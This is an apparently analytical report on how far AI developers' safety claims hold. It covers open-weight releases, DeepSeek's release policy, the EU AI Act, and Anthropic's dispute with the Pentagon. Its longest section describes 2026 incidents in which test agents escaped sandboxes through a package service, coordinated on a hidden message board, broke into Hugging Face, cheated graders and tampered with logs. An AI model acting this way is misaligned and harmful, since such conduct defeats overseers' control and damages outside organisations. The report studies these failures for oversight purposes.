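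Licence terms depend on the user's willingness to obey them, and some licences hardly restrict use at all. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which, as Inc. Russia notes, allows commercial use and modification. A stricter DeepSeek licence bans some uses, such as harming minors, and requires anyone who passes the model on to impose the same bans. According to an automated summary, ConductAtlas' *DeepSeek Open Source License*, the licence also lets DeepSeek cut off violators remotely. DeepSeek could do that to an account on its own servers, but a copy on somebody else's computer never has to connect to DeepSeek. The licence may still deter a company that fears a lawsuit, but it gives little protection against an anonymous criminal.

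An end date fails for the same reason. A developer could add code that stops the model on 31 March, but whoever runs the model can change the computer's clock or delete the code. The developer also can't recall the model by taking down the official download page, because existing copies would remain. If the developer publishes a safer version, the people it is most worried about will keep the old one.

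A safety claim for an open-weight release therefore can't borrow the limits in the claim about the twenty security firms. It would have to read more like this:

> Anyone may use this model for any purpose, with any tools and documents, after removing its refusals or training it further. We estimate that its release will add less than one in a thousand to the chance of a cyberattack costing more than $10 million, however long people use it.

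In the sceptics' inequality, *b* is now 1, so the risk inside the bounds no longer matters and the developer has to estimate r_out directly. It also has to add up the risk over many years. Suppose the release adds 0.1% to the chance of a catastrophe in its first year, and each later year adds a fixed share *q* of the year before, because defenders fix flaws and attackers move on to better models. The total is then at most

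0.001 / (1 − q)

The total added risk is 0.2% if the yearly risk halves every year, and 1% if it falls by only a tenth every year. A hosted model with the same first-year risk would add about 0.05% over a six-month window, after which the developer could decide whether to continue.

### DeepSeek's release policy

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its systemic risk policy, stating for the first time when it would withhold a model's weights. It removed the summary from its website the next day, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article by the Chinese news site 观察者网 that described the contents from copies readers had saved. It is unclear why DeepSeek removed the summary or whether the policy still applies.

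The policy covers four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. Manipulation here means persuading or deceiving large groups of people or influential decision-makers. DeepSeek gives a model a separate level in each area by comparing it with other companies' models. The journalist 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, describes the levels as follows:

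| Level | How the model compares in that area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary assessment |
| L2 | At least as strong as the strongest open-weight model, but weaker than the frontier models | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards and approval by DeepSeek's ethics committee, which has at least seven members; DeepSeek also considers a staged release |
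| L3 | At least as strong as the frontier models | No publication unless the red-line analysis shows a safety margin that DeepSeek has recorded internally |

A red line is an outcome DeepSeek treats as unacceptable. The analysis estimates how close the remaining risk comes to that line, given where people will use the model, who might misuse it and which capabilities would help them. If the margin is too small, DeepSeek can postpone the release, release another version instead or limit some of the model's abilities.

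DeepSeek also assesses online access to a model and release of its weights separately. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains that approval to offer a model through the website or to programmers does not authorise DeepSeek to publish the weights. Before publishing any weights, DeepSeek tests the model in all four areas without the online service's filters. This is a clear improvement on a single claim about both, because the company cannot then use evidence about a filtered service to justify a release without filters.

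But removing the filters doesn't reproduce everything a downloader can do. A model that refuses to write malware in DeepSeek's test may write it after a stranger edits the model for an hour. The policy also considers whether a model is inclined to use its abilities. 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive from one that also tends to. That distinction is useful for a hosted model but a weak basis for publishing weights, since anyone who downloads them can train the model to behave differently.

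Another problem is that the levels are relative. A model at L1 adds little to what people can already download, which is a reasonable argument about marginal risk. But if one careless company publishes a dangerous model, that model becomes the new reference, and every slightly weaker model falls into L1. DeepSeek says it records each model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one, which might address this if the company acts on the figure.

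Outsiders can't check the condition for L3, because DeepSeek records the safety margin internally. They might also disagree about where the red lines are. According to the Bulgarian report *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, DeepSeek says the lines rest mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion. DeepSeek promises a model card with every release, summarising the test results and the reasons for the decision. It also commissioned Concordia AI, a safety organisation, to assess one of its models independently, and Concordia published the results in November. That is more than most Chinese developers have offered. The Bulgarian report cites an October 2026 count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety tests for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies.

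After a release, DeepSeek watches public reports and research about the model and takes complaints through a contact channel. The company may learn this way that something has gone wrong, but it can't withdraw the copies people already have, so almost all the protection has to come from the decision about whether to publish.

### How long a closed model's limits protect

DeepSeek's middle level is for models that fall between the best open-weight model and the frontier. The size of that gap also matters to closed developers, because once an open-weight model has the same dangerous ability as theirs, people they have turned away can download it instead.

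Estimates of the gap differ, partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI, a research organisation, put the average lag at about three months in October 2025, using an index that combines many general tests. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) said that Chinese models, especially open-weight ones, seemed to have caught up with their global counterparts or even pulled ahead. In 2026, Free Systems' *Self-Regulation Meets the Open-Weight Problem* argued that Chinese open-weight models were about as "dangerous" as American models that had faced government hurdles before release. This implies a gap close to zero for the models it discusses, although it is an opinion about danger rather than a measurement of the lag.

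Suppose a developer restricts a hacking model to vetted users for six months, and an open-weight model with the same ability appears after three. The developer's claim about its own model is still true in month five, and the model's marginal risk may even have fallen. But a hospital that took the claim to mean that criminals would lack this ability for six months would be wrong for the last three. If the open-weight model had appeared after eight months instead, the restriction would have protected the hospital for all six.

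Even a three-month lead is useful if the vetted users spend it fixing software flaws, as the partners in Project Glasswing were supposed to do. It is less useful against biological weapons, because nobody can make people resistant to them in three months.

Open-weight models' lag on general tests may also be a poor estimate of their lag in a dangerous area. Alibaba and Tencent have released advanced models with reduced abilities in offensive hacking, according to the Bulgarian report, so those models could match a closed rival at ordinary programming and still trail it at cyberattacks. The opposite could happen if a company trained an open-weight model specifically for hacking. Anyone making a claim that relies on the gap should therefore measure it in the area concerned and list the release of any open-weight model that closes it as a trigger.

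### When another company changes the purpose

Most businesses that run a model build something on it, such as a tool that answers customers or sorts job applications. The model's developer may never have considered that use.

The EU's AI Act handles this through a system's "intended purpose", which is the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The intended purpose covers what the provider says in advertising and sales statements as well as in the instructions and technical documentation. A company therefore can't rule out recruitment in its terms while its sales staff offer the system to recruiters.

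The purpose matters because it helps to determine whether the system counts as high-risk, which brings the heaviest duties. Article 25 makes another firm the provider of a high-risk system in three cases:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

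Suppose a software company sells an assistant for drafting letters, and an employer starts using it to rank job applicants. The Act lists evaluating job candidates as a high-risk use. Once the Act's high-risk rules apply, the employer becomes the provider and must manage the system's risks, document the system, make human oversight possible and show that the system meets the Act's requirements. The software company is no longer the provider of that system, but it must still give the employer the information and technical access needed to comply, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its assistant into a high-risk system.

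If the employer used the assistant to write advertisements instead, the purpose would change but the legal duties would not, because writing advertisements isn't a high-risk use. The rule depends on the Act's list of sensitive uses, not on the limits in the developer's safety claim, so a use can exceed those limits without changing anyone's legal duties.

A firm that builds its own system on a general-purpose model is the provider of that system from the start, so Article 25 isn't needed to make it one. The model's developer keeps separate duties for the model, including a duty to explain its capabilities and limitations to the firms that build on it. A firm that retrains the model may take over some of those duties, but the threshold is high. Guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025 suggest treating the firm as the provider of a new model if its changes used more than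 a third of the computing power that went into the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so a firm could make a model much more dangerous without becoming its provider under this test.

It makes sense to assign a duty to the firm that changed the purpose, because that firm knows about the change. But this gives the original developer no evidence that its own claim still holds. Article 25 requires the original provider to help the new provider, but doesn't require the new provider to announce the change.

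How much the developer can observe depends on where the model runs. If the employer sends its requests to the developer's servers, the developer can see hundreds of CVs arriving with standing instructions to rank them, provided it keeps the data and somebody looks. It can't see whether a manager reads the CVs or just rejects the bottom half of the list. If the developer has agreed not to retain the employer's data, it sees much less. If the employer runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the developer learns about the use only if someone reports it, such as a journalist, a researcher or an unhappy applicant.

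A developer that hosts its model can still close the account of an employer that breaks the terms. The employer may then switch to an open-weight model of similar ability. That would end the first developer's responsibility, but it wouldn't change what happens to the job applicants.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The AI Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so limits on those uses depend mostly on other law and on contracts. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows what can happen when a government refuses contractual limits.

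Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the two sides later failed to agree on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the Pentagon worried people might die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation.

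On 3 March 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. This allowed the Pentagon to bar Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors did for it. The Pentagon asked some contractors to certify that they weren't using Anthropic's products, and gave itself until 30 September to end all activities involving the company.

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts and got opposite results. In August, a federal judge in California found the first one unlawful and permanently blocked it. The designation was made under a law about the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system. The judge also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*,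 reports that the judge did not consider the company's products a meaningful threat to national security.

On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the second designation two to one. The law behind it, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" will interfere with a system, and the majority held that the government didn't have to show hostile intent. The dissenting judge disagreed. The majority relied on evidence that researchers at one agency had asked Claude questions it would not answer, and that Anthropic had objected that an operation under consideration would breach its terms of use. It also found that the designation followed from Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term, not from its public statements on safety.

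The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The law firm adds that Anthropic had already resolved the refusals the court cited. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* describes a broader ruling, in which training alone could constrain the Pentagon's operations even if Anthropic had no access to the deployed model.

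On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). In late November, therefore, the second designation was still in force and the first was still blocked.

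The appeals court ruled that the government may exclude a developer that insists on limiting military use, but it did not forbid such limits. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* interprets the decision as treating the restrictions themselves as a possible supply-chain risk. A developer can still refuse to sell on the customer's terms, but it may lose other companies' Pentagon work as well as its own contract. A company with less money than Anthropic, or with more of its revenue from defence, would probably find that hard to accept.

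"All lawful purposes" is also a limit, but a much weaker one for a safety claim. It changes whenever the law changes, and the customer's lawyers will often be the first to interpret it. An outsider could more easily tell whether a weapon selected and attacked a target without a person's approval than whether a secret surveillance programme was lawful.

Anthropic's limits were of some use, because they gave the company a reason to object in advance to at least one potential operation. But the public record doesn't show how often the Pentagon stayed within the terms, or whether Anthropic would have known about violations. And if the Pentagon replaces Claude with a model whose developer accepts all lawful purposes, Anthropic can truthfully say that nobody uses Claude for mass surveillance, but mass surveillance will be no less likely.

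### What survives the handover

Most restrictions that last are either hard to undo or ones the developer can still enforce from its own servers.

| Restriction | Downloaded weights | Business using a hosted model | Government customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters, monitoring and account closure | Lost | Kept | Kept only if the developer runs the service |
| Refusal training | Users can remove it | Kept, unless the developer allows retraining that weakens it | Kept, unless the government obtains a version without it |
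| Dangerous knowledge left out of training | Kept until users supply it | Kept until users supply it | Kept until users supply it |
| Licence or contract | Deters firms that fear a lawsuit | Enforceable if the developer notices a breach | Works while the government accepts it |
| End date | Fails | Developer can switch off access | Depends on who controls the running copy |

Until there is better evidence, a developer releasing open weights should rely only on what the model still can't do after a determined person has modified it. A claim that filtering the training data removed an ability would be much more credible if several independent teams tried and failed to restore that ability to a frontier-sized model. Each team would need several months and a realistic budget to retrain the model and give it documents and tools. So far the best results for filtering come from small models, and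 larger ones may be better at working out what their training data left out.

Evidence is missing on how often business customers use the model for the purpose they declared. Developers could find out by auditing a random sample of these customers, with a contractual right to see how people act on the model's answers. A low breach rate in the sample would support a bounded claim far better than the wording of the terms does.

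Checking that a government kept to the limits would require an inspector with security clearance, access to the logs and permission to report a breach outside the chain of command. A ruling by the full appeals court could make it easier for Anthropic to insist on its limits, but it wouldn't show whether a government that had accepted them was complying.

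## Whether limits on an AI agent's affordances hold

Sharkey and colleagues used a hypothetical example to warn that an AI system may gain affordances that its developer hasn't listed. In 2026 several developers found that agents meant to be offline had real internet access. People had misconfigured some of the environments, and agents had found a way out of others.

### What OpenAI thought it had isolated

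In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), observers called the break-in the first real-world case of a developer losing control of an AI system, though the immediate consequences were limited.

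OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to find and exploit flaws in software. It wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it left out the safeguards used in the customer versions. That made the isolated environment the main barrier between the agents and other people's computers.

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), each agent was to be isolated in its own sandbox, a closed-off virtual computer without direct internet access. Agents sometimes need to install software, so the sandboxes could reach an internal service that fetched packages from the internet. An engineer inspecting a sandbox would have found no internet connection, even though the agent could reach a machine that had one.

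A network connection is probably still easier to check than a model's behaviour, but the inspector has to work out what the agent could make each machine within its reach do.

### Ten weeks of warnings

On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent in a training run a spreadsheet task that depended on files it couldn't reach. The agent tried and failed to get internet access through the package service, but left a file there in the process. Four days later another agent used the service to leave a note asking for a missing file, and other agents began to find such notes and add their own. They didn't have to break into anything, because OpenAI had given them all the same login. The notes let the agents share what they learned, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately.

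| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package service | An internal team saw messages and forbidden internet access at about this time, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how significant the messages were |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the service and scanned the research network | Staff traced an alert to ExploitGym and advised that the test didn't need to stop |
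| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Took it offline, closed the known routes and resumed cyber tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again by a new route and rebuilt their message board | Did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 19–20 July | Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | Investigated an alert, stopped the tests and connected the agents with the attack on Hugging Face |

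OpenAI took 11 days to notice the July escape, and nearly eight weeks passed between the agents' first internet access and an effective response. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the technical report shows that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The June alert is the most striking because the monitoring worked and staff correctly identified the source, but they apparently didn't treat an agent outside its limits as a reason to stop the test.

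OpenAI later removed the package service from the research environment, put stronger isolation around each task and locked away the model behind most of the attack. It also promised, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), to monitor the written reasoning of its stronger models whenever they use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

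### Why the agents kept trying

The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 were 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the July message board. The agents tried hardest to get around their limits when they couldn't finish the task within them. A developer that tests a sandbox only with solvable tasks will probably see far fewer escape attempts than would occur in use.

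METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July (Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Within four hours, agents had found a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. According to OpenAI, trying to get the cheats accepted was pointless because its version of the program didn't run the check that the agents were trying to pass.

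Some agents also acted on permission that nobody at OpenAI had given. One agent, about to run code on Hugging Face's systems, wrote in its reasoning, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm." It paused until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, then treated this as authorisation and continued. Other agents refused to take part. A claim that an agent acts only with approval should therefore specify who can approve an action and how the agent can tell whether the approval is genuine.

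The model behind most of the attack was in training while the earlier message board and internet access existed. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the limits became more common during one of the training runs that produced the model, and that the training rewarded them. So a leaky sandbox may have made the model more likely to attack the next one. A developer in this position can't just repair the sandbox and keep relying on its old evidence about the model's tendencies. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI itself concluded that alignment, or training models to do what their developers intend, had failed as much as security had.

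### What the investigators could examine

Most of the evidence about the earlier warnings comes from OpenAI. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Their statement, in beSpacific's repost of the report (2026), says that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

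A commenter on the LessWrong version of the report criticised OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers.

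### Set up wrongly, or crossed by the agent

Anthropic's breaches had a different cause. In late July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left the test machines connected to the live internet. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in an offline simulation. Infosecurity Magazine's headline described Claude as having "escaped" testing, though the open connection meant there was little to escape from. Eduard Kovacs of SecurityWeek reports that the partner was Irregular, a security firm also involved in similar incidents at Meta, and that Irregular has begun to publish detailed explanations.

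If a developer writes "no internet access" about a connected machine, the claim is false before the agent does anything. In the sceptics' inequality, the chance of a breach, *b*, is 1 from the first day. But a simple check before the test could have revealed the connection, and a weak model would have had the same access as a strong one, so the error is little evidence about whether a properly closed environment would have contained the agent.

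A model that believes it is in a simulation may also attack targets that it would leave alone if it knew they were real. Anthropic's incidents are therefore weaker evidence about its models' willingness to break rules than OpenAI's incidents, in which some agents wrote that their actions were probably unauthorised and carried on.

When an agent crosses a working boundary, the claim may still have been true when the developer wrote it. In July, OpenAI's agents got out through flaws that nobody had known about. Because *b* can rise with the agent's abilities in such cases, the developer needs new evidence about the boundary each time a stronger model is put behind it.

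日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI had misconfigured part of a training network and that, on 20 September, an agent used the gap to send a question to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the work after two and a half hours, then paused training of its most capable models and added two independent layers of blocking.

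Detection was far faster than in July, and the access was more limited, but stopping the agent was still slow. If the alert was among the most severe, the response took several times longer than the 30 minutes OpenAI had allowed itself in August.

Other cases took much longer to deal with. The TechRadar article says that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach of the portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. This is the delay before notification, not detection, but it matters to the people affected. Under a three-month safety claim, nearly the whole period would have passed before the Australian government heard that the limits had failed. The same article says that a false tip one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days.

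### How often agents exceed their limits

Nobody can work out a breach rate from these incidents, because the companies haven't published how many comparable runs had no incident. According to the TechRadar article, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions between July and October. Its author's tally, which includes other documented cases, is more than 80. About half reached somebody outside the company. His company sells security services, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

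ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". The state still has to prove this. Even if it does, the court will need to ask what counts as an incident, since an agent that looks up an answer online and one that breaks into a company could each count as one.

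In August, AISI reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8% of runs. With a sample of this size, the true rate under the same test conditions could plausibly be from about 4% to 14%. The number of runs with unsanctioned actions is a better guide than the number of actions, because an agent that has gone outside its limits once may do so again in the same run for the same reason.

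In September, AISI reported that models in a simulation had attacked targets outside their task without being asked to. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards off, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

This comparison suggests that stronger models may exceed their limits more often, either because they attempt more attacks, succeed in more of their attempts, or both. If both models attempted the attack in 40% of runs, Astra would need to succeed in 73% of its attempts and Sol in about 16%, and the whole difference would come from skill. If both always succeeded when they tried, the whole difference would come from how often they tried. A developer would need to know both rates, because better training might reduce the number of attempts, but only a better boundary would make those attempts less likely to succeed.

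### What the tests cannot tell us about ordinary use

Neither OpenAI's July tests nor AISI's September simulation measures how often an agent's limits fail in ordinary use, because most customers don't switch off an agent's safeguards, ask it to hack something and leave it unsupervised with an impossible task.

After the incident, OpenAI tried to measure part of the difference by building a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the standing instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. OpenAI made this measurement itself and hasn't shown that the same reduction applies to other tasks.

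A hundredfold reduction may still leave many failures. Suppose an agent compromises infrastructure in one in 50 test runs, but only one in 5,000 runs with the ChatGPT setup. A million equally tempting tasks with that setup would produce 200 failures. The actual number would probably be much lower because few ordinary tasks are so tempting, but estimating it would require knowing how many are.

The result also gives developers a reason to re-examine a bounded claim whenever they change the instructions or software around a model, even if the agent's tools stay the same.

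OpenAI also ran its monitoring methods on records of the incident and concluded that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitoring better at recognising this kind of behaviour. The next incident may look different, so tests on new kinds of escape would be more convincing.

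### OpenAI's position in November

On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets out its safeguards from training to public release. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI now says the Hugging Face breach showed that developers can't rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI still relies on sandboxes, most of all during research, because it doesn't think that alignment alone can yet prevent harm. It trains frontier models without a live internet connection, inside a restricted sandbox, a virtual machine and a network boundary. It uses groups of its strongest models to attack these barriers, and it monitors all the models' activity. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system automatically stops the work.

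OpenAI has also built a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. In September, most of the delay came between detection and the stop, so a faster control helps only if a person or program gives the order quickly. Automatic stopping should help more, if it detects the escape.

Several layers are better than one, but how much better depends on whether they fail together. If each of two layers fails once in 100 attempts and the failures are independent, an agent gets through both once in 10,000 attempts. If half the failures of one layer also disable the other, the agent gets through both once in 200. In July, a single package service gave the agents both a way to communicate and a way out, which is why OpenAI now emphasises independent controls.

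The limits change again when OpenAI's staff start using a model in their work. The model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages, its source code and parts of its infrastructure. OpenAI has deliberately removed much of the isolation, so it depends more on alignment, classifiers and monitoring. A safety claim about this use can't assume "no internet access", even if every sandbox in the research environment holds.

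### Refuted or repaired

These cases can be read as refuting safety claims based on limited affordances, at least for models that are good at hacking. OpenAI found the agents' first route to the internet, closed it and resumed testing, and the agents found another within about a day. It then rebuilt much of its research environment, but an agent got out again in September. Each repair dealt with a known route, so it could not establish that no others existed, which the safety claim required. A developer may also be unable to close every opening without making the agent useless. The package service, for example, existed because agents needed software.

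The other reading is that the claims worked as bounded claims should. A single log entry can disprove a claim as specific as "These agents have no internet access", and engineers can use the log to find what to fix. The September escape was also smaller, and OpenAI noticed it in minutes instead of days. Alspach (2026) reports in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* that some experts think the repair needs to go further, and that the models best at hacking may need completely isolated test environments.

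Both readings fit what has happened so far. The July agents disproved the claim that OpenAI's environment was closed, but two escapes aren't enough to show whether repairs are catching up with the models. OpenAI now also says, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from repeated attempts and scores. That could help with repairs if the documentation includes attacks on the environment as well as a description of its barriers.

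A test could separate the two readings. A developer would keep one repaired environment unchanged and let several generations of models try to escape it, giving each the same time, computing power and number of agents. Some tasks would be impossible, and the agents would sometimes be able to communicate. Outside testers would keep the logs on machines the agents couldn't reach and record how often each model tried to escape, how often it succeeded, and how quickly the developer detected and stopped it. The developer would then repair any routes the models had found and repeat the test.

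The developer could repair its claims if escapes became rarer after each fix, even for stronger models. If each new generation of models found new ways out as easily as the last, any claim that depends on the boundary would be false or soon become false. If agents kept escaping but the developer always stopped them within minutes, it would have to give up the claim that they have no internet access, but it might be able to support a claim that limits how long an agent stays connected and what it can do in that time.

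A few attempts without an escape wouldn't show that the limits hold. By the earlier arithmetic, even 300 independent attempts without one would be consistent with a true escape rate of 1%, or 1,000 escapes in 100,000 equally difficult training tasks. The trend in escapes across models and repairs would be more informative than a single result with none.

OpenAI has agreed to let four outside organisations examine its work. ITPro reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect it. Goodfire will analyse models during training, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. These projects should produce better evidence about how the agents behave and how likely they are to be caught misbehaving,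 but none involves repeatedly attacking the same sandbox. OpenAI already runs such attacks with its own models and could publish the success rate for each model and version of the environment.

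## How long test results stay valid, and whether triggers lead to action

An escape rate for one model in one version of a sandbox may be accurate on the day of the test. Someone relying on it six months later needs to know what has changed, even if the model's weights are the same. They also need reason to think the developer will act if the change is for the worse.

### What people can add after training

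Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early estimate of how much people can improve a model after its original training. They reviewed five kinds of improvement: tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing between several answers, and further training on better data. To compare them, they asked how much more computing power the original training would have needed to achieve the same gain. If an improved model trained with compute *C* scores as well as an unimproved model trained with compute *C′*, then

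compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

For example, Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion parameters that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so learning to use tools improved Toolformer's results on these tests by as much as a more than 20-fold increase in training compute would have. Teaching it to use the tools took about 0.1% as much compute as its original training.

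Most of the improvements in the review had a gain above five, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, often could calculate only a lower bound, and don't have high confidence in any single estimate. The gains could be narrow. Training a model to follow instructions was worth more than 3,900 times the compute on tests of that skill, but gave no gain on many other language tests.

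Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", in which developers apply protections before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous. One fivefold improvement would use up most of a sixfold margin like the one in Anthropic's first policy. Improvements can also combine. On mathematics tests, fine-tuning a model on carefully cleaned data produced a gain of more than 67, and also having the model vote among many of its own answers raised it to more than 2,000.

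A claim about a hosted model can exclude some of these gains. Anyone with an account can write better prompts, and many customers can build scaffolds. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so the developer can forbid it or test each changed version. The developer of an open-weight model has to allow for all five kinds of gain.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games in which a model must work out the rules and the goal for itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two sets of scores for the same model, each from a different harness (the software that connects the model to the games). The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The "Provider Adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off.

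| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard harness, raising effort from low to maximum more than tripled the score. A tester who tried only that harness could easily have concluded that Astra's limit was about 63%. With the adapter, Astra scored far higher even with no reasoning effort, and its best run cost about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

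OpenAI had reported a similar effect five weeks before Astra's release. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The official harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness had also deleted the oldest moves once the record grew long.

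Suppose the games had measured a dangerous ability, and the developer had set 80% as the danger level. A safety claim based on the standard harness would have been false from the start, because the better harness already existed. The tester would never have found out what the model could do, but an outsider who saw the higher score months later might think the test had gone out of date.

The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% is a stronger warning for outside testers who use the same generic software for every company's models than for developers, who would normally preserve their own model's reasoning when testing it. Because the games are also a narrow kind of task, the gap is not a general estimate of how much a safety test misses.

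Changing harnesses can also distort comparisons between models. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, used the adapter for one model and the standard harness for the other. A developer renewing a safety claim should therefore test the model with the old harness to see how much it has changed, and with the best available harness to judge whether it is dangerous.

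Astra can also build some of its own scaffold. In a separate trial, ARC Prize let it run code while it played, and it wrote map readers, search programs and planners for each game. In a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, then added others for combat and predicting patrols. A developer can't assume such a model will have only the tools that people had built when it was tested.

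### Budgets, attacks and rivals

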